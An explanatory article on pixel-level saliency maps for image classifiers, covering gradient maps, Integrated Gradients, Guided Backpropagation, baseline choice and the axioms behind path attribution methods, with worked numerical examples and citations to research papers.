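# Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation: why pixel-level saliency maps are noisy and hard to evaluate

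## What is a pixel-level saliency map meant to show?

A saliency map is an image of scores, one per pixel, meant to show how much each pixel matters to a machine-learning model's output. Researchers make these maps mostly for image classifiers, programs that take in a photograph and return a label such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". Such a classifier contains millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why a particular photograph got its label. The map is easier to look at because it has the same layout as the photograph, with bright spots for important pixels. Guided Backpropagation (2014) and Integrated Gradients (2017) are two of the best-known methods for computing saliency maps.

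### From pixels to a class score

A computer represents a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three per pixel, for the red, green and blue channels. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the list has 150,528 entries. An image classifier is a function that turns this list into class scores, one for each possible label. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which brought gradient saliency maps to large image classifiers, used a network with 1,000 labels and 1.2 million training photographs.

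A raw class score is usually called a logit. Most classifiers then apply softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials to give probabilities that add up to one. The probability of "gazelle" can therefore rise because the gazelle logit goes up or because the logits of other classes go down. Simonyan and colleagues gave this as their reason for using logits when they generated synthetic images typical of a class, and their saliency maps use logits too. An attribution is the share of a model's output credited to one input feature, here one pixel, and it can be negative. A recent survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also defines attribution on the logit.

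Between the pixels and the logits lies a stack of layers. In the notation of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a network with three layers is

f(x) = W³ φ(W² φ(W¹x + b¹) + b²) + b³

where x is the list of pixel values, each W is a table of learned weights, each b is a list of learned constants, and φ is a simple nonlinear function. In most image classifiers φ is the ReLU, max(0, t), which passes positive values and blocks negative ones. Many of the layers are convolutions: a small window of weights, often three by three, slides over the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, which produces a grid of responses known as a feature map. Pooling layers shrink these grids by keeping the largest value in each small neighbourhood, or the average. Convolution and average pooling are only weighted sums, so in such a network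 all the nonlinearity between pixels and logits comes from the ReLUs and from any pooling that picks a maximum.

The gradient of a logit with respect to the image is a list of derivatives, one per pixel value. Each derivative measures how fast the logit would change if that value changed by a tiny amount. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute the list in one backward pass from the logit, multiplying by the weights of each layer. At a ReLU, the gradient passes through only if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. At a max-pooling layer, it goes only to the position that held the maximum. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, but computing a saliency map leaves the weights fixed and continues the backward pass to the pixels.

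A network with two pixels shows how this works. Let x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, and let there be two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with a logit of 3h₁ + 4h₂. The first unit has the value 1.5. The second unit's input is −0.5, so its ReLU outputs zero, and the logit is 4.5. Only h₁ contributes to the gradient, which is 3 × 2 = 6 for the first pixel and 3 × (−1) = −3 for the second. If the second pixel is brightened to 1.1, the second unit opens and the gradients become 6 − 4 = 2 and −3 + 4 = 1. Brightening the second pixel further now raises the logit instead of lowering it, although no weight has changed. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write the general case as a sum over all paths from a pixel to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights and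 the derivatives of the nonlinear functions along it. With ReLUs those derivatives are one or zero, so each of the enormous number of paths in a deep network is either open or shut.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The plain gradient map is this gradient shown as an image. Simonyan and colleagues justified it by analogy with a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight is a natural measure of that pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one photograph, and the weights of that function are the gradient. A large value means that a small change to the pixel would move the score a lot. The approximation does not guarantee that such pixels lie on the object, but Simonyan and colleagues expected them to, and had some evidence. They used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 localisation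 contest and reached a 46.4% error, with a network trained without any boxes. The winner, which was trained on object locations, had a 29.9% error.

But how sensitive a score is to a pixel can differ from how much of the score came from that pixel, even in a linear model with three pixels. Suppose the score is 5a + b − 3c, where a, b and c are the pixels' brightnesses on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

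| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| c | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The score is 1.4. It is most sensitive to pixel a, but most of it came from pixel b, which has the smallest weight but is very bright. Pixel c has a sizeable gradient but contributed nothing. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the same difference with two investments. If capital in ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, the next dollar should go into the second. But if someone put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the result and the second for $10,000. They call the effect of the next dollar local attribution and the amount each investment contributed global attribution, and argue that people who want an explanation usually want the global kind.

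The last column of the table, gradient times input, is also a saliency method. In *Not Just A Black Box* (2016), Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues described it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero, and reported that it improved saliency maps substantially. The estimate is exact for a linear model but can be far off for a deep network, because it assumes the slope stays the same all the way from the input to zero.

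It also depends on what zero stands for. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black is zero, a classifier that recognises a black ball on a white background will never produce a map that highlights the ball. Many networks encode pixels differently. The one in the 2013 paper took images with the average subtracted, so zero meant an average pixel. If we subtract 0.5 from each brightness in the table and adjust the constant to keep the score at 1.4, the contributions become −2, 0.4 and 1.5. The gradients stay the same, but the black pixel now has the largest positive contribution, because an average pixel in its place would have lowered the score.

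*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed Integrated Gradients, which explicitly compares the photograph with a chosen baseline image, often black. The method averages the gradient over a series of images that run from the baseline to the photograph, then multiplies each pixel's average by that pixel's difference from the baseline. It averages the gradients because a model's output can flatten out, so a pixel that did much to raise the score can have a gradient near zero at the photograph itself.

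*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which instead changes the backward pass by discarding negative signals at every ReLU. The resulting map is sharper than the plain gradient map but, as the paper notes, is no longer a true gradient.

### Turning the numbers into a picture

All these methods produce three signed numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel, but a heatmap shows only one. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value of the three, while Shrikumar and colleagues added them up. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) tests saliency methods on photographs of damaged barley grains and compares four rules: the mean, the maximum, the largest absolute value and a root-mean-square. The choice of rule affects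 which pixels stand out. A pixel with 0.6 in red, −0.5 in green and −0.1 in blue disappears when the channels are added, because they sum to zero, but it scores 0.6 under the largest-absolute-value rule and may be among the brightest points on that map.

A related decision is whether to keep the sign of each value in the map. Smilkov and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the data. Handwritten digits in the standard test set are always white on black, so a positive gradient means evidence for the digit. In ordinary photographs the sign depends on context, since a dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones. Absolute values made clearer pictures for these photographs, but they discard information that can be useful, such as the difference between the edge and interior of a lesion. When Sundararajan and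 colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, they laid positive attributions over the retinal image in green and negative ones in red. The edges of the lesions came out positive and the interiors negative, so they inferred that the network attends to the boundary.

The next step is to scale the brightness. A few pixels usually have gradients far above the rest, and if the largest one sets the scale, nearly everything else goes black. Smilkov and colleagues recommend capping values at the 99th percentile. Most software also scales each map separately, so the strongest pixel of a weak map looks as intense as the strongest pixel of a strong one. Tětková and colleagues avoid this by using one scale for a whole set of images. Finally, some maps are combined with the photograph. For their object-recognition examples, Sundararajan and colleagues multiplied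 the photograph's pixels by the attributions. The resulting picture is recognisable, but partly because of the photograph itself. Gradient times input has a similar weakness before the map is displayed. Smilkov and colleagues observe that an edge between black and white in the photograph can produce an edge in the map where the gradient has none.

A different family of methods scores regions of the image instead of individual pixels. Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), stops the backward sweep at the last convolutional layer, averages the gradient over each feature map to get a weight for that map, adds the weighted maps together and keeps only the positive values. For two standard networks of the time, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which software then smoothly enlarges to the size of the photograph. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports that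 noise still often dominates pixel-level gradient maps. A Grad-CAM map made from only 196 numbers cannot show pixel-sized speckle, but it cannot show fine detail either. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM marks the cat's body for "tiger cat" and the dog's for "boxer", but not the stripes that make the cat a tiger cat. Guided Backpropagation shows the stripes, but its maps for the two labels are almost identical.

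### Plausible and faithful

The map that looks most sensible among these options may not reflect how the model reasons. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates an explanation's plausibility, how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. The paper is about language models, but its argument also applies to images. Wang and colleagues recall a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map for that classifier would highlight the snow, which looks like a mistake, so someone choosing by eye could prefer an unfaithful map that highlights the animal's face.

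Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual grounds. They argue that asking people to rate explanations does not help, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that users do better work with the explanations is not enough either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions that came with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights did not show how the model reached its predictions.

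The bias can also work against good methods. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour maps that match their expectations and so penalise methods that may follow the network more closely. Tětková and colleagues note that a network may rely on patterns so unlike human perception that an accurate account of them looks like nonsense to people. But Selvaraju and colleagues remark that a completely faithful explanation would have to describe the entire model, and nobody could read it, so Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness measured by degree.

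Many gradient maps look like static. Smilkov and colleagues considered that the scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision, or that the raw gradient might be a poor proxy for importance. Both would produce the same speckled picture, so a viewer cannot tell them apart from the map alone.

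## How does Integrated Gradients compute a map, and what does the baseline do to it?

### Saturation

Integrated Gradients is meant to deal with saturation, in which a network's output flattens as an input keeps changing. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues illustrated it with a network that has one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. Moving x from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 therefore raises the output from 0 to 1. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0 and a plain gradient map gives x no importance. Multiplying the gradient by the input also gives 0.

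Real image classifiers saturate too. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gradually brightened 30 random photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, from black to their normal intensity. They recorded the top class's score in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier. The score levelled off for all 30 photographs, for most of them at about a fifth of full brightness. They suspected that this happens late in training, because once a network has learned a feature well, the photograph lies far from the point where the label would change, and small changes no longer move the score.

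For example, in a photograph of a reflex camera, the pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those areas slightly raised the score for "reflex camera", from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so the classifier did not need them.

Softmax causes part of the flattening. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) points out that the gradient of a class probability p contains the logit's gradient multiplied by p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Using logits avoids this shrinkage but doesn't eliminate saturation. In the GoogLeNet experiment, the logits and the outputs of intermediate layers also levelled off.

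### Averaging the gradient along a line

Integrated Gradients also collects gradients from places where the output is still changing. Write x for the photograph, x′ for the baseline and F for the class score. For any α between 0 and 1, the image x′ + α(x − x′) is a blend in which every pixel has moved a fraction α of the way from its baseline value to its value in the photograph. If the baseline is black, the blends are just darker copies of the photograph. The attribution of pixel value i is

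IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average of that pixel's gradient over all the blends, and the factor in front is how much the pixel's value changed. In the one-ReLU network, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average is therefore 0.5 and the input changed by 2, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

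The attributions always add up to the change in the score in this way. To see why, follow the score along the line and call it g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)). By the chain rule, its slope is the sum of every pixel's gradient times the speed at which that pixel is moving:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), or F(x) − F(x′). The right side becomes the sum of the attributions, so

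Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is called completeness, one of several axioms that attributions should satisfy according to the 2017 paper. A ReLU network has kinks where no derivative exists, but the line from the baseline to the input normally crosses them at isolated points, which do not affect the integral. The proof works for any baseline.

Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a network with millions of weights, so software replaces it with a sum. It takes m evenly spaced blends, runs backpropagation once on each, and averages:

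IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, 2, …, m

With a single step and an all-zero baseline, this is exactly gradient times input.

There is some evidence that the averaging brings the map closer to the object. In 2016 Sundararajan and colleagues compared the method with the plain gradient on 100 photographs in which people had drawn a box around the object. They picked photographs where blacking out the box lowered the score a lot, which showed that the network needed something inside it. Integrated Gradients put a larger share of its attribution inside the box on 82 of the 100, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points. They warned that the surroundings can also contribute to a prediction, so attribution outside the box isn't necessarily an error.

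### A network with two inputs

The 2017 paper also contains a network small enough to work through on paper:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

With the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the output is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. At a point (3α, α) on the line between them, the outer ReLU receives 3α − 1 − α = 2α − 1, so it outputs 0 until α reaches 0.5. Both gradients are 0 over that first half of the line, and over the second half they are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so their averages are 0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying these by the differences between the input and the baseline, 3 and 1, gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1, as completeness requires. Gradient times input would give 3 and −1, which add up to 2 even though the output is 1.

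We can approximate the integral with five steps, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The outer ReLU is active at three of the five, so the average gradients are 0.6 and −0.6, and the attributions are 1.8 and −0.6. The attributions total 1.2, but the score changed by only 1, so five steps are too few. With 21 steps, the total is 1.05.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this comparison as a routine check. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference, and they advise using more steps if the gap is larger. For a translation network, which is highly nonlinear, they needed 100 to 1,000 steps. But the check can understate the errors in individual attributions, because errors of opposite sign cancel. In the five-step example, the attributions are off by 0.3 and −0.1, but the total is off by only 0.2.

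Cancellation also keeps the method from fully escaping saturation. Miglani and colleagues split the line at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its rise. In Inception-v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, that point came 28% of the way along on average. By completeness, the attributions from the flat part, the remaining 72% of the line, add up to a tenth of the total. But when they measured attributions by size, ignoring sign, the flat part contributed about 2.5 times as much to the map as the steep part. In two other networks the ratio was about 1.8.

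This is possible because the score stays flat when the pixels' effects cancel out, even if the individual effects are large. Attributions of 50 and −50, for example, satisfy completeness as well as two zeros do. The flat stretch also produced visibly noisier maps. Maps from the steep stretch alone changed less when Miglani and colleagues added small random changes to the photograph, and they did better in tests that remove pixels in order of rank. The integral does include gradients from where the score is rising, as the usual account says, but gradients from the flat stretch dominate the map, at least in these three networks. Miglani and colleagues suggest plotting the score along the line before relying on the map.

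### Pixels that match the baseline

If a pixel has the same value in the photograph as in the baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero, and so is the pixel's attribution, whatever the gradients are. With a black baseline, a black object therefore gets zero attribution, just as the black ball did under gradient times input.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show this on a photograph of a killer whale. With a black baseline, the map leaves out the black parts of the whale. With a baseline of another colour, it leaves out the pixels of that colour instead. They also imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. For a patient with a reading of 0, an all-zero baseline gives blood sugar no importance, although a level of 0 would be fatal. They acknowledge that some of this is intended, because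 the baseline stands for missing information and a map should not highlight what is missing. But black is also an ordinary colour, and a classifier may have learned to use it.

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues advised choosing a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the photograph's score. They added that a low score is not enough. Someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, but a map computed against that picture would contain traces of the alteration. They therefore wanted a baseline with no signal at all, and proposed black for images. They noted that random noise would also qualify, but black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

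The choice of baseline can change the whole map, even among uniform baselines with a score of exactly zero. Here is the two-input network again at input (3, 1), with three baselines in which both inputs have the same value.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 1, so completeness gives no reason to prefer one baseline over another. If 0 is black and 3 is white, the black and white baselines give different attributions, each correct for the comparison it makes. Against the black baseline, x₁ gets a positive attribution and x₂ a negative one. Against the white baseline, x₁ gets zero because it is already white, and x₂ gets credit for the whole output because it is dark.

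### Blur, noise and averages

Sturmfels and colleagues consider several replacements for the constant-colour baseline. One is the image farthest from the photograph within the allowed pixel range. No pixel can match its baseline value, but the image contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it hardly represents an absence of information. A blurred copy of the photograph is closer to what people mean by missing detail. But blurring barely changes pixels that resemble their neighbours, so the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is small in smooth areas and the map emphasises fine texture and edges. Random noise avoids this bias, but some of its pixels will be close to the photograph's by chance, and these come out dark for reasons unrelated to the model.

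Averaging over many baselines keeps the map from depending on the quirks of any single one. In a version called expected gradients, each step picks a random baseline, often a photograph from the training set, and a random point on the line from it to the input. It then multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the baseline. The map is the average of these products over all the steps. A black pixel on the whale now differs from most of the baselines and can receive attribution. Completeness still holds, with the baselines' average score replacing the score of a single baseline, but the sum needs more steps to converge.

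Averaging over baselines also changes what the attributions measure. If we average the black and white rows of the table above, x₁ gets 0.75 and x₂ gets 0.25. These values compare the input with an image that is equally likely to be black or white, and they match neither row. Someone also still has to choose which images to average over. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients (2026)* is an attempt to get the stability of sampled baselines with less computation.

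Sturmfels and colleagues tried to rank the baselines by removing the highest-rated pixels from 1,000 photographs and measuring how far the logit fell. Training photographs and uniform noise did better than most baselines. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when they "removed" pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the test may favour baselines that resemble its method of removing pixels. They did not name a best baseline.

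Changing only the baseline nearly doubled Integrated Gradients' score in one test. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution (2026)* reports scores for the ordinary method on 500 ImageNet photographs, using DiffID, a measure based on inserting and deleting pixels in order of rank, where higher is better. The method scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with an image of the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy.

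### Shifting the input

The colour that zero represents, in an all-zero baseline or in gradient times input, depends on the pixel encoding. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) based an experiment on this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with pixels from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0.

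The second network needed no new training. If a unit in the first layer computes w·x + b and every input moves by m, then replacing b with b − w·m leaves the unit's value unchanged. The two networks therefore had the same weights, and the same output and gradients for every digit. Their plain gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation maps were identical, but their maps from gradient times input and from Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline differed. For Integrated Gradients, this was because the all-zero baseline was a black image in the first network and a white one in the second.

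A baseline filled with the smallest pixel value in the dataset passed this test, since that value is black in both encodings. It failed when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixels unevenly. They added a checkerboard to every digit and corrected the first layer as before, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps. They then worked backwards from a hand-drawn cat to find the shift that would produce it in the maps. These maps showed a cat as the explanation for a digit, although the network's predictions had not changed.

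If we shift the baseline image together with the data, the differences (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) and the gradients along the line stay the same, so the Integrated Gradients map does not change. The problem in the experiment is the rule for picking the baseline, such as "all zeros" or "the darkest value", which is applied without considering what those numbers mean after the shift. Such rules are common. Miglani and colleagues used a zero baseline in all their experiments. In their encoding, this baseline was a grey image. A reader who sees only "zero baseline" in a paper cannot tell which colour of pixel gets no attribution.

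### The search for a neutral baseline

Recent papers have tried to replace these conventions with a definition, but they disagree about what makes a baseline neutral. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) define a neutral baseline as an input on the decision boundary, where the classifier scores the classes equally. With two classes this means an output of 0.5, not the near-zero score recommended in 2017. Among the boundary inputs that resemble the training data, they choose the one nearest to the example being explained. If the baseline is distant, the line from it to the example can cross the boundary more than once, which mixes gradients from unrelated parts of the model. So far they have tested the idea only on synthetic data, the most realistic of which were simulated brain images.

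Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, also define neutrality by the model's output, but for any number of classes, all of which should be equally probable. Their method starts from the photograph, alters it in small steps to move the prediction towards an even split, and adds up the gradients along the way. The user no longer has to supply a baseline image, but the procedure still ends at one, and the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the photograph and its output for that final image. The path depends on settings for step size and smoothness. They found a clear improvement on one of their evaluation measures and competitive results on the others.

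Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, choose the baseline by its input instead. They argue that finding an image that produces a chosen output is close to impossible for a deep network, whereas zero brightness is the natural starting point for describing a picture. They therefore use a black image as the baseline and accept whatever output it gives. That output may not be zero. For example, DETR, an object detection model, returns boxes and class scores even for a completely black image. The map then explains how the output differs from the one for black. This interpretation is consistent, but black objects still get no attribution because their pixels match the baseline.

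A zero baseline is a problem in medical images, where dark regions can be a sign of disease. In pressure recordings of the oesophagus, for example, low values can mean that the normal muscle contractions are absent, and a zero baseline suppresses attribution there. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, instead use a generative model to produce a healthy version of the same patient's image to use as the baseline. They tested this on oesophagus recordings, chest X-rays and brain scans in which annotators had marked the diseased region. Replacing the zero baseline with healthy versions from a diffusion model, one of their two generators, reduced the share of attribution outside the marked region from 85% to 75% on the oesophagus recordings, from 92% to 85% on the chest X-rays and from 65% to 60% on the brain scans.

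That is an improvement, but most of the attribution still falls outside the marked region. The comparison also partly favours the new baseline. A healthy version differs from the original mainly where the disease is, so the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) pushes attribution there regardless of what the classifier uses. This cannot fully explain the improvement, because the difference between the two images alone did much worse, with 90% or more outside the region on all three datasets. But if a classifier relied on, for example, a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray and the generated image kept the label, the label would get zero attribution. Geiger and colleagues caution that their classifiers may use information outside the marked regions.

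A healthy version of the scan is still a well-founded baseline if the question is why the model called this scan diseased rather than healthy. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression (2026)* makes the general point that an explicit baseline specifies the question. For a weather model, the candidates it lists include the average for that day of the year, a reference forecast and another run from the same set of forecasts, depending on what the explanation is for. The choice of baseline can therefore be principled once somebody has decided on the comparison. The question "Why is this a killer whale?" doesn't specify a comparison, and none of these papers establishes a baseline that would be right for every photograph. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and want researchers to report them with the map.

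## What do the axioms behind Integrated Gradients guarantee?

Even with a fixed baseline, there are infinitely many ways to divide the change in score among the pixels. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to justify their way of dividing it, but they did not think experiments could do so. One common test alters the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far the score drops. However, the score may drop only because the altered photograph looks unlike anything in the training data. Another test measures the share of attribution inside a box around the object, but a classifier may also use the surroundings, such as the leaf under a cabbage butterfly. When a map does badly, the cause may be the altered data, the model or the method, and the researchers could not think of a test that would distinguish among them.

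"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses axioms, which are rules that an attribution method should obey on every network. Researchers can check a method against an axiom with a proof or a counterexample, without knowing the correct saliency map for any photograph.

### Six rules for dividing a score

Sensitivity (a) requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient breaks this rule in the saturated one-ReLU network from the previous section. Guided Backpropagation breaks it too. Sensitivity (b), which economists call dummy, requires a zero attribution for any feature that the function does not depend on. In f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁, the second pixel gets zero attribution, whatever its value.

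Linearity applies to models that combine other models. If a hospital averages the scores of two networks, and a pixel's attribution is 0.4 in one and 0.2 in the other, linearity requires an attribution of 0.3 for the average. Completeness, the rule that attributions add up to the change in score, matters most when people use the score itself and not just the top label. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums.

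Two features are symmetric if swapping them never changes the output. Symmetry preservation requires such features to get equal attributions when they have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline. For the function (x₁ + x₂)², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the attributions total 4, so each feature must get 2.

Implementation invariance requires the same attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every input. Here are two such networks, the first of which is the two-input example from the previous section:

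f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Their inner parts differ only when x₁ is below 1, and there both networks output zero. DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar and colleagues, can nevertheless give them different attributions. It replaces the gradient at each ReLU with the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the input of f's outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 0.5 and the attributions are 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the outer ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1 and the attributions are 2 and −1. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, because it uses only the gradients of the whole function.

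Sundararajan and colleagues wanted this axiom because training can produce different weights for the same function, and they saw no reason for the explanation to change with the weights. But if two networks produce the same outputs through different internal steps, a method that satisfies the axiom gives them the same map, so the map can't show how they differ.

The axiom also doesn't make maps stable from one trained network to the next. Two networks that start from different random weights may be equally accurate, but they rarely compute exactly the same function, so their maps can differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning that one is close to a linear function of others, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof, which the proof checker Lean has verified, starts from equally good models that rely on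 the features to different degrees. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one model to another. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so this is a realistic worry for saliency maps.

### Paths and shared costs

Most of these axioms come from economics, where cost-sharing rules divide the cost of a project among participants, and the cost depends on how much each of them demands. Integrated Gradients is the same calculation as a cost-sharing rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974, with pixels in place of participants and the class score in place of the cost.

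Their rule belongs to a larger family, the path methods. Choose any route γ(t) that leads from the baseline at t = 0 to the input at t = 1. At each point on the route, multiply a pixel's gradient by the speed at which that pixel is changing, then add up the results:

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(t) dt

Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. Other routes give attributions with the same total but can divide it differently. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) illustrates this with the function x₁x₂, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). If we draw the route in a square with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the attribution of x₁ is the area under the route and the attribution of x₂ is the area above it. The diagonal gives each of them one half. A route that raises x₁ to 1 before raising x₂ runs along the bottom edge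 and up the right side. On this route x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, because raising x₁ has no effect on the product while x₂ is zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues began their 2017 argument for Integrated Gradients with a theorem that the economist Eric Friedman proved in 2004. They took it to mean that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness together. They then used symmetry to choose among the paths. Suppose two interchangeable pixels start at the same value and end at the same value, but the path raises x₁ ahead of x₂. In the function x₁x₂, each pixel's gradient is the current value of the other, so the pixel that lags behind has the larger gradient and gets more credit, although the two play identical roles. If the path separates the pixels only for a short stretch, they also get unequal credit for a function that behaves like the product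 on that stretch and stays constant elsewhere. The two pixels therefore have to rise together, and Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

### One left shoe and three right shoes

Averaging attributions over several paths can also satisfy all six axioms. The best-known method of this kind is Shapley–Shubik, the basis of the explanation tool SHAP. Shapley–Shubik switches the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, records how much the output changes at each switch, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

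The 2017 paper compares Integrated Gradients with Shapley–Shubik on min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). If x₁ is the number of left shoes and x₂ the number of right shoes, the function counts pairs. Along the straight line from baseline to input, there are always three times as many right shoes as left ones. Only more left shoes would make more pairs, so Integrated Gradients gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Shapley–Shubik averages over the two orders in which the left and right shoes can arrive. Whichever kind arrives second completes the pair and gets the credit, so each variable gets one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

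Neither division shows that a pair needs both kinds of shoe. We lose the pair if we take away either the left shoe or the right shoes. By that measure each side is worth 1, but the values then add up to 2, which violates completeness. Someone who wants to know which pixels a classifier cannot do without therefore has a reason to reject completeness.

Sundararajan and colleagues had practical objections to using Shapley–Shubik on images. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be ordered in 10,000 factorial ways. Even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, whereas Integrated Gradients usually needs a few hundred gradient computations at most. They also suspected that Shapley–Shubik would produce artefacts, because it feeds the network unfamiliar mixtures of pixels from the photograph and the baseline.

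### Gaps in the proof

The symmetry argument does not establish that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. The axiom constrains the path only when interchangeable pixels match each other in both the photograph and the baseline. Lerma and Lucas gave a family of paths that also preserve symmetry but are straight only for matching pixels and bend for all others. They admit that the example is artificial, and they still recommend the straight line because it is the simplest choice.

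Later papers propose curved paths for practical reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts its path to the network to reduce noise, and includes a proof that the method preserves symmetry. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) repeats the 2017 uniqueness theorem, then argues that its curved paths preserve symmetry for the networks it explains.

Lerma and Lucas also made the proof of completeness more rigorous. For the function max(x₁, x₂), with a black baseline and two equally bright pixels, the straight line from baseline to input runs entirely along the function's kink. The function has no derivative there, so Integrated Gradients is undefined for that input. They proved completeness for the kinds of function that common networks compute, provided the derivative exists at almost every point on the line.

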